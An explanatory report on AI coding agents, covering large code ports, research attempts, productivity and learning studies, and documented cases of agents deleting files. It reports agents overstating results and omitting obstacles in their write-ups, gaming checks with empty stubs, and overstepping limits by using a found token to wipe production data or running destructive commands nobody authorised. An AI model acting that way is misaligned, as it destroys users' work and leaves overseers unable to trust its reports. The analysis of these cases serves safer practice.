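Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old Zig version and the new Rust version. The work could be divided by file, and the compiler and tests produced a list of specific errors for the agents to fix. Sumner kept design decisions to a minimum by asking for Rust that closely resembled the original Zig, and left improvements for later.

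It also helped that merging the code didn't release it to users, so the team had time to run security reviews and look for further bugs before publishing a final version. When an agent changes a live system directly, the team doesn't have that time before the changes take effect.

Both accounts come from companies that sell the agents they used, and a company whose rewrite failed would be less likely to write about it. The two projects show that agents can do work on this scale, but not how often such attempts succeed.

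### Open-ended research

Research is harder because there may be no existing answer to compare with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had agents invent a new way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

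The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, and neither fully solved the task.

This test was demanding and used only one method for comparison. Many human researchers would probably also fail to match a good published result on request. The experiment is evidence that agents couldn't replace a successful research team on this problem, but they might still be very useful to one. Owen and Bye point out that AI can already write research software, create datasets and optimise a measure that someone has defined.

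In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, including writing and running the code for the experiments, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

Ordinary office work can be open-ended too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

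### Inaccurate reports of finished work

In Epoch's experiment, the agents' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. This is worse than admitting failure, because it would mislead anyone who read only the write-up. Checking the claims means going back to the data, which can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

An agent can also mislead by not mentioning obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

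In the notes application, an agent might be unable to open the database and so never run the migration. If it truthfully reports only that it wrote the migration and that the tests pass, the developer may wrongly think the feature is ready. Asking the agent to list anything it couldn't do should help. Running the application and restoring a deleted note is a better check, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

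### Do agents make developers faster?

An agent can complete a task without saving anyone time, because the developer still has to explain the task, wait for the result and review it. The best-known experiment on this is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

For a METR study, 16 developers provided 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

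The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. The developers in it also knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The gap between their beliefs and the recorded times is still a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved, including those in the table of rewrites.

METR published results from a second experiment in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks both understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial may therefore have missed the people who gain most from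 it.

More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research across the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that progress is about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measures how fast the company's models improve, not how fast its developers work.

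Timing ordinary tasks misses another benefit, which is that agents can let a team do work it would otherwise not attempt. Sumner thinks that without agents the Bun team would never have attempted the port, a year of work by hand, and would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

### Which features of a task predict success?

The most important feature of a task is probably a reliable automatic check, which lets an agent find its own mistakes and keep working until it has fixed them. The check has to cover what the user wants, or the agent may satisfy it with something useless, as happened with Bun's empty stubs. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

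Coding agents are more likely to complete a task when they have an existing example of the right behaviour and all the relevant facts in writing. An agent can't take account of a decision that people made in a meeting and never recorded. The user's knowledge matters too, since someone has to supply missing facts and recognise a bad result.

The time a task would take a person is only a partial guide to whether agents can complete it. Agents succeeded at the Bun port, which would have taken people a year, but failed to design useful evaluations, which probably takes an expert far less time. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Much of the port could be divided up in this way, so its success doesn't mean that agents can handle any job that takes a year.

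For the notes application, these features suggest very different prospects for jobs that might all look reasonable in a list of requests:

| Job | What could show that the result is right | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Move the application to another programming language | The old version and its tests | Good, if the tests are thorough |
| Add the trash page | Tests for deleting and restoring, plus a person trying the page | Good for the behaviour, less certain for the design |
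| Find out why search is sometimes slow | A measurement that reproduces the problem | Good once someone can reproduce it |
| Decide which new feature would attract the most users | Nothing in the project | Poor, though the agent could build several versions to try |

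## Which skills in the user make these agents work better?

Users get more from a coding agent when they understand the problem they want it to solve, and knowing how to program probably helps too. The evidence for both is correlational. Randomised experiments have found that people who let AI write their code often learn less from the work, which could leave them worse at checking the AI's code.

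### What Anthropic found in 400,000 sessions

The largest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read and classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users. They left out automated runs, in which nobody talks to the agent.

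For each session, the model listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). In the notes application, the developer would decide that deleted notes stay recoverable for 30 days, and the agent would decide how to write the database query.

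The model also rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precise the user's instructions were, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. The rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language counts as a beginner. In Anthropic's other example, an accountant with no experience of Python wants a script to reconcile accounts. The accountant counts as an expert at the task because they can state exactly which rules the script must apply and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong at the end of the month.

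A session counts as a verified success if the model judges that the user achieved the goal and finds firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a commit or pull request that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. "Trouble" in the table below means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
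|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to be enough for most purposes.

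Novices may have succeeded in more than the 15% of sessions counted as verified successes, because verification requires firm evidence. Someone who builds a working budget tracker without tests or commits leaves no such evidence unless they tell Claude that it works. Part of the gap in verified success may therefore come from professional habits such as testing and committing code. Those habits are less likely to explain the gap in partial success, which doesn't require such evidence.

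Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Anthropic concludes that agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming.

Each prompt from an expert user also led to more work, about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Much of this gap comes from differences in the tasks, the models and the users' occupations. After Anthropic accounted for these, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

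### Does expertise cause the success?

Novice and expert users may differ in ways other than expertise, because nobody assigned them to these groups. Anthropic accounted for some of these differences in its figures on expertise and success by comparing similar sessions.

| Objection | What Anthropic did about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Experts may choose tasks that suit agents better | Compared tasks of the same kind, subject and estimated value | The estimates of value are coarse and may miss differences in difficulty |
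| Models improved over the seven months | Compared sessions from the same month | Very little |
| Experts may simply be professional programmers | Compared people in software occupations with each other, and likewise everyone else | Some people in other occupations can program |
| One transcript supplies both the expertise rating and the outcome | Checked its classifiers against automatic records and another model | A session that goes well may make the user look expert |
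| A user's confirmation counts as evidence of success | Also reported success without requiring firm evidence | The model's judgement may still depend on what the user says |
| Anthropic sells Claude Code | Published the full text of its classifiers | Outsiders can't examine the private sessions |

The most serious problem is that a model judges both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript. If Claude misreads a reasonable request and the session goes badly, the model may rate the request as vague because of what happened next. The automatic records can confirm that a session changed some code, but not that the user was an expert. Testing users beforehand, or rating only their first message, would better separate expertise from the outcome.

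A transcript also leaves out what people do outside the conversation. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of experienced developers, points out that a prompt can't show whether the developer later checked the application. An accountant might compare the script's output with last month's books, find no mistakes and not mention it. To the model, that accountant would look the same as one who never checked.

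The explicit confirmations matter most when comparing occupations. Managers had the highest verified success rate, slightly above that of software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers' skills may carry over to directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to say when they have what they asked for.

Experts run into trouble less often, and when they do, the task is worth about twice as much on average. Anthropic thinks these differences may explain part of the gap in recovery. But harder problems should make experts recover less often, which would, if anything, hide some of their advantage.

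Expertise probably helps, since an agent is unlikely to apply a reconciliation rule that nobody gave it, but how much it helps is far less certain. Independent researchers could learn more by running Anthropic's classifiers on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, although this wouldn't solve the problem of the shared transcript.

### Does it still help to know how to program?

An independent study suggests that computer science achievement and writing skill predict how well people build software with an AI agent. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested 100 university students in Zurich who had all taken an introductory computer science course. The students built small web applications by describing them to an AI agent, and they never saw the code. A grader who didn't know their other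 scores rated the applications. The students also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay.

Computer science scores correlated with the quality of the applications at 0.39, and essay grades at 0.29. After adjusting for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but was still statistically significant, while the correlation for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Together, computer science and writing scores accounted for only about 21% of the variation in quality. Students who used language models more frequently did slightly worse, which suggests that practice with AI tools isn't enough by itself.

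This result and Anthropic's conclusion seem to conflict because the two studies compare different things. The students all worked on the same unfamiliar tasks, and they could explore sample applications before starting. None of them knew the problem from years of work, as an accountant might, so differences in programming knowledge could matter more. Anthropic's users mostly chose their own problems, and a lawyer who automates a check on contracts knows things about the problem that a programmer doesn't. Anthropic's comparison between occupations also appears to use plain percentages, without the adjustments in the table above, so it may hide a benefit from programming knowledge if software workers attempt harder tasks.

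Experienced developers act as though their knowledge matters. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. Of the 11 who were building something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Nine of the 13 were working in their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made.

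Three others, who were working outside their field, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't always read its code. They still watched its decisions and the program's output closely, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages. So some of a developer's skill seems to carry over to unfamiliar work. However, Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the more careful developers got better results. They also recruited their survey respondents from GitHub users who were active in AI projects.

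### Specifying, judging, checking and recovering

"Expertise" covers at least four different skills, and a user can be good at one and poor at another.

Specifying, or telling the agent what the result must do, depends mainly on knowing the problem and writing clearly. In the Zurich study, the graded quality of students' prompts correlated with the quality of their applications at 0.48, more strongly than either test score did. Thorgeirsson and colleagues also cite earlier research on novices' prompts, in which the information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary. The accountant can therefore write a good request without knowing programming terms. Some specifying happens before the request. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had written standing rules for the agent about readable code and testing.

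Judging a plan takes both kinds of knowledge. The accountant would notice that the plan omits refunds, but might not notice that it stores money in a number format that causes small rounding errors. A programmer with no knowledge of accounting might catch the rounding problem and miss the refunds. None of these studies tested which users judge plans best, and Anthropic's figures on planning decisions show only who made them, not whether they were good.

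Checking an agent's work can require knowledge of the subject, because tests can miss errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites the case of a physicist supervising a coding agent on scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist saw that one calculation was physically invalid. A programmer without a background in physics would probably have accepted the code.

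Anthropic's figures suggest that novices are much worse at helping the agent recover from errors. When their sessions ran into trouble, they gave up without producing any code 19% of the time. Someone who can say "the March total is wrong because it counts this invoice twice" gives the agent far more useful information than someone who says "it's still broken". But when the script can't run because a software package is missing, an accountant's knowledge of invoices won't help.

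### An experiment on learning a new library

Checking and recovering are also the skills most likely to suffer if people stop writing code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning in 52 people, most of them professional or freelance programmers. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

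Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. The assistant was not an agent, so participants had to paste or type its code themselves. Then, without AI, all participants took a 14-question quiz on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs.

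The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is slightly less than the 17-point gap between those averages. Either way, the difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

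The gap was largest on the questions about finding bugs. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think people learned partly by solving those errors unaided.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
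|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix bugs repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

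People who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as the average person without AI. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but these groups were tiny and people chose their own approach. The more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues that the paper's experiment can't support its main conclusion. The group without AI apparently had no automatic code completion, while the assistant gave the other group correct syntax. Everyone also worked under time pressure, and there was no later test of what they remembered.

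The unequal tools are a good reason to distrust the speed comparison. They are a weaker objection to the quiz result, because the group without AI scored higher even though worse tools and more stress would be expected to lower its scores. The time pressure is a stronger objection, since it may have pushed AI users to hand over more of the work than they would in a job where they needed to know the library.

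In the first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and used screen recordings for the main experiment.

### Later experiments, including one with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up with a real coding agent. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code from memory.

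| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users built more accurate games in less time but did worse on three of the four types of question. The largest gap was in recognising their own code, but this is partly a test of memory, and people tend to remember what they typed. The gap in understanding what the code is for is more worrying. The groups were practically equal at predicting the effect of a change, which may be closer to what a reviewer has to do, though Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

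All the students then had to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The analysis suggests that starting with better code helped the agent users, but that their weaker understanding cancelled out the advantage.

The few agent users who accepted changes one file at a time understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, scoring 78% on average compared with 62%. They also knew more about web programming to begin with, so careful review may not explain the whole difference.

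This study tested whether students understood one program, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere, and both groups had some AI help, so it doesn't replicate Shen and Tamkin's experiment. It still suggests that the problem isn't limited to chat assistants.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) added the missing later test. In the study, 55 students did three short programming tasks in C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the other group 69%. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the other group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group seems to have taken in less during the tasks, since it forgot no faster afterwards. The paper also cites an earlier study of Python beginners that found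 no significant effect on retention, immediately or a week later.

### Do people lose skills they already have?

There is much less evidence about programmers forgetting skills they have practised for years, such as debugging, than about them failing to learn new ones, such as how to use a new library. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, the evidence in software engineering consists of industry usage data and people's own reports. The review's main example comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4%. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so critics doubt that the doctors lost any skill.

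The programming experiments also don't test the kind of knowledge that mattered most in Anthropic's study. An accountant who already knows the reconciliation rules probably won't forget them because an agent writes the Python, but a trainee who asks an agent to reconcile accounts before ever doing it by hand may not learn the rules at all. Research outside programming suggests this risk is real. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people improved substantially at empathic communication by practising it themselves and getting feedback from AI. The trainee might likewise do better to reconcile the accounts first and then ask the agent to look for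 mistakes.

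## How do agents delete files that nobody asked them to delete?

Most of the best-known accidental deletions seem to have happened because the agent misjudged what a command would affect. The agent had a good reason to delete something, but the path it used also led to other files. Sometimes the agent also did something nobody had authorised, such as using a credential it happened to find. Requiring a person to approve the plan first would probably have prevented few of these losses, because the plans would have looked fine.

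### What an agent can reach

An agent on the user's computer runs commands with the user's permissions, so an agent working on the notes application could reach everything listed in this table unless a sandbox or other barrier prevented it.

| Within reach | Example | What a mistaken deletion could destroy |
|---|---|---|
| The project | `notes.py` and the project's saved history | The code, and possibly the means of restoring it |
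| Other folders | Documents, photos, other projects | Files that have nothing to do with the task |
| Connected drives | An external disk, the office file server | Backups, or colleagues' work |
| Synchronised folders | Dropbox, iCloud Drive | The copies on the user's other devices too |
| Stored credentials | Saved passwords and access tokens | The user's ability to log in |
| Remote systems that those credentials open | The live database | Customers' notes |

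Stored credentials, such as access tokens, extend an agent's reach the furthest. An access token works like a password for programs, and developers often keep tokens in ordinary text files. An agent that reads such a file can use the token to change or delete whatever the token allows on a remote server.

Deleting files by command also has fewer safeguards than dragging them to the Trash. The usual commands, `rm` on macOS and Linux and `rd` on Windows, bypass the Trash or Recycle Bin. With common options, they delete a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt.

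The venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. He alleged that the agent instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* explains that the loss at first looked permanent because the agent had used terminal commands, so the photos weren't in the Trash. iCloud had already synchronised the change, and there was no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to restore tens of thousands of items.

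### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. It makes an honest mistake when it tries to do something the user authorised, but the command affects something else.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to empty the notes application's test database. If the agent also deletes old log files because the disk is nearly full, it is being overeager. If a settings file wrongly lists the live database as the test one, the agent can empty the live database while trying to do exactly what the developer asked.

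Different safeguards work against these two kinds of error. A clear instruction, or a check that compares each action with the request, could protect the log files. Neither would do much to protect the live database, because the command to empty it looks just like the command the developer wanted. Both errors differ from deliberate manipulation, in which someone plants instructions for the agent to find.

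### The test copy that led to the originals

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files of real work. Several news outlets covered the case, but their articles all trace back to that post, which is no longer online. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

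The developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) quotes the key sentence as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The first 10 of the 11 repair tasks went well.

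The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror. Claude Code found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. But the mirror wasn't entirely a copy. It contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder elsewhere on the disk. A simplified version, with invented names, might look like this:

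```
C:\options\
  live\                 the real project
    .git\               its saved history
    data\
      2024.csv
      2025.csv
  mirror\               the test copy
    analysis.py         a true copy
    data\  -->  C:\options\live\data\   (a junction)
```

A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another one. Opening `mirror\data` shows the contents of `live\data`, so `mirror\data\2025.csv` and `live\data\2025.csv` are two names for the same file. Removing the junction deletes only the pointer, but deleting the files inside it deletes the originals. The mirror presumably used junctions to avoid duplicating large folders, a common reason to use them.

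According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found, but left the junctions themselves in place. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, which the agent was supposed to replace. The developer counts the other 48,218 as part of the live project.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. At more than 450 files a second, even a developer watching the screen would have had little chance to save much. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop and read its message. Fadilpašić (2026) takes the headline *'I broke something'* from that message.

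The script also damaged the `.git` folder, where the version-control tool Git keeps a project's history. According to InternetUA, Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents needed to restore the files were gone. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. Reddit users suggested trying recovery software or the shadow copies that Windows sometimes keeps.

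Many of the more than 1,400 replies blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions. The developer should have kept a copy, but the instruction was clear, and the agent was probably trying to follow it. It wrongly assumed that everything inside the mirror's folder belonged to the mirror. Nobody asked the agent to write a new script, so it was perhaps somewhat overeager, but rebuilding the mirror did involve replacing the old one. This was mainly an honest mistake that a hurried programmer could also make.

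### Commands with the wrong path

Sometimes the mistake is visible in the command itself. In 2025, a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old project, and later described the outcome in a Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The log showed this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are folders in the project. The fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder, which on a Mac contains almost all of the user's files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* lists the desktop, documents, downloads, family photos and years of project files among the losses. The command also deleted the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, so apps could no longer log in. Claude Code lost its connection to Anthropic's servers. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in alarming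 stories, but readers can understand what the command does without relying on Docker's account.

It is less clear why the agent included the home folder. The project may have contained a folder named `~`, which programs sometimes create by accident. The agent may have meant to remove that folder, but the shell reads an unquoted `~/` as the home folder. This is a guess, and a simple slip would have had the same result.

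More capable models have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case from August 2026 in which the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier error. The agent afterwards wrote "Sorry, typo". Deleting a temporary backup would have been reasonable, so this again looks like an honest mistake about a path.

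Other vendors' agents do this too. On Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe posted a message from an Antigravity agent that had tried to delete one conflicting folder named `[id]` but had instead deleted the web application's entire folder, including all the source code. Some Windows commands treat square brackets as special characters, so such a name is easy to mishandle, but the agent's message doesn't confirm that this was the cause.

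In that message, the agent also wrote that its command "went rogue". Explanations like this deserve some scepticism. People can check an agent's report of which command it ran against a log, but the agent's account of why it chose that command may just be a plausible story written afterwards.

### Testing a safeguard on real files

A second case from August 2026 is harder to classify. A developer wrote that Claude had tested a sandbox it was building by running a deletion command on the developer's home directory. The sandbox didn't work, so the command deleted the files. Campbell (2026) shared a screenshot of the post.

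Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* is probably about the same incident. In the headline, Tom's Hardware attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which presumably means that two parts of a script used the same name for different paths. It also suggests that an automatic switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may have contributed.

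These explanations imply different kinds of error. If the agent deliberately ran the test on the real home directory, it took a serious risk that the developer hadn't authorised. It couldn't have been certain that the sandbox worked, because that was what it was testing. But if the variable collision replaced a harmless test folder with the real one, the agent made an honest mistake about a path, much like the one in the mirror case.

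### A law professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus," he wrote on X the next day, in a post quoted in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026).

According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude had left a message naming the files it deleted: the final syllabus for fall 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Claude had also found one incorrect page reference in the notes but hadn't corrected it.

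Claude handled the aftermath better. It reported the deletion before Baude had noticed and, before trying to repair the damage, asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Stopping there was sensible, because an agent that has just misjudged one command could make recovery harder by running more. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

Nobody outside the case knows what false belief led to the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes an apology in which Claude blamed its own carelessness but didn't explain which command went wrong or why. Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface is public.

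The syllabus was a Word document, and the notes may have been too. Agents often convert such documents into plain text and delete the converted copies when they finish. A cleanup command that also matched the originals would cause this kind of loss, but only the trajectory could show whether that happened. Baude's request didn't require deleting any files, so the agent may have made an honest mistake while cleaning up after itself, or it may have been overeager and deleted old files it considered clutter.

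### A credential that opened the live system

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 seems to combine both kinds of error. According to Cross, an agent in Cursor, running on a Claude model, reportedly deleted the company's production data, which its live service depended on, along with the backups. The agent had been troubleshooting a staging environment, a test version of the live system, when it found an infrastructure token, a credential that lets a program manage servers and storage.

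An agent is overeager when it uses a token that nobody supplied for the job, even to fix the problem it was given. This agent presumably also made an honest mistake about what the token controlled, believing that its action would affect only the staging environment. Either error alone might have been harmless. Someone could have given the agent a credential limited to staging if it had asked, and deleting data with a token that covered only staging would have done much less damage.

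Credentials make this kind of mistake especially hard to notice. A path such as `~/` shows where a command will act, but a token is just a string of characters, so the agent has to look up its permissions or ask someone who knows what it controls. The agent also deleted the backups, which suggests that the access it used covered them as well as the original data.

In the notes application, the developer might ask the agent to find out why the test version can't save notes. The agent could find a hosting token in an old settings file and use it to reset the storage. If the token also gave control of the live application, the agent could erase every customer's notes, even though the developer never mentioned the live application.

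### How often does this happen?

News reports can't show how often agents delete files without being asked, because sessions in which no files are lost are rarely reported. The cases that become public also tend to involve a well-known victim, a very large loss or a funny apology. The mirror developer described ten successful tasks and one disaster, but we can't infer a failure rate of one in eleven from that, since the developer wrote the post only because of the disaster.

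Some losses probably never become public because nobody notices them. *Claude Code ate my repo* describes a near miss. A mistake had left Git's index with one file instead of 876. When the agent stopped, the harness automatically saved the index as a new version of the project, which recorded 875 files as deleted. A model then described the change as "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files", which anyone skimming the project's history would have taken for routine tidying. The previous version was still in the history, so the files should have been recoverable, but only if someone realised they were missing.

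Developers sometimes blame an agent for deletions it didn't cause. One publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping changes not yet saved in Git, then found that a tool the developer had built and left running was wiping them.

It is hard to judge from news stories how often agents delete files by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 100,000 ended in a serious accidental deletion. A service with a million sessions a day would then cause ten such losses daily, enough for a steady supply of news stories. If the rate were ten times higher or lower, the news might look much the same. At the original rate, a developer who ran 2,000 sessions a year would have about a 2% chance of suffering such a loss that year. Many people would accept that risk for files they can restore, but not for their only copy of 15 years of photos.

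A reliable estimate of how often agents delete files unasked would require complete logs from many ordinary sessions, or experiments that repeatedly put agents in the same hazardous situation. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions was large enough, but it measured success and expertise, not lost files. OpenAI found that its newest models take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than earlier ones, which doesn't show how often real users lose data.

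### Would an approved plan have helped?

For each of these cases, it is easy to write a plan that a careful user would have approved.

| Case | A reasonable plan | What the plan would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy, September 2026 | Delete the old mirror and build a new one | Some of its folders led to the live project |
| Mac home folder, 2025 | Remove three unneeded folders | The command had a fourth item |
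| Home directory, August 2026 | Delete the temporary backup | The path was the user's home directory |
| Family photos | Delete temporary Office files | The agent would also delete a folder of photos |
| Baude's notes | Check the page numbers and correct them | The agent would delete something |
| PocketOS | Find and fix the fault in staging | The agent would use a token that reached production |

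A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and in most of these cases the intention was fine. The agent had a false belief about the computer, such as where a folder leads. In the Mac case, reading the command would have been more useful than reading the plan, because the command contained `~/`. In the mirror case, even the command might have looked safe, because a script that deletes only paths beginning with `mirror\` can still destroy the live files.

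Claude Code wrote its deletion script after finding that the existing one couldn't do the job. If it found this out during the work, as seems likely, a plan approved beforehand would probably have called for running the existing script. Approving the plan also wouldn't have stopped the agent from writing a new script, because Claude Code doesn't limit the agent to the steps in an approved plan.

Plans are more useful against overeager actions. If the PocketOS agent had written "use the infrastructure token from the settings file", someone might have objected. Baude would surely have objected to a plan that included deleting his syllabus. But this works only if the agent has already chosen the action when it writes the plan, and then does only what the plan contains.

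A plan can help with honest mistakes if it makes the agent check its assumptions. The list of assumptions in a Waypoint plan, for example, might have exposed the belief that the mirror contained only copies. For a task like this, the developer could add two lines to the plan:

```
Before deleting anything, list every junction in the mirror
and where it leads.
If the existing script does not work, stop and ask.
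```

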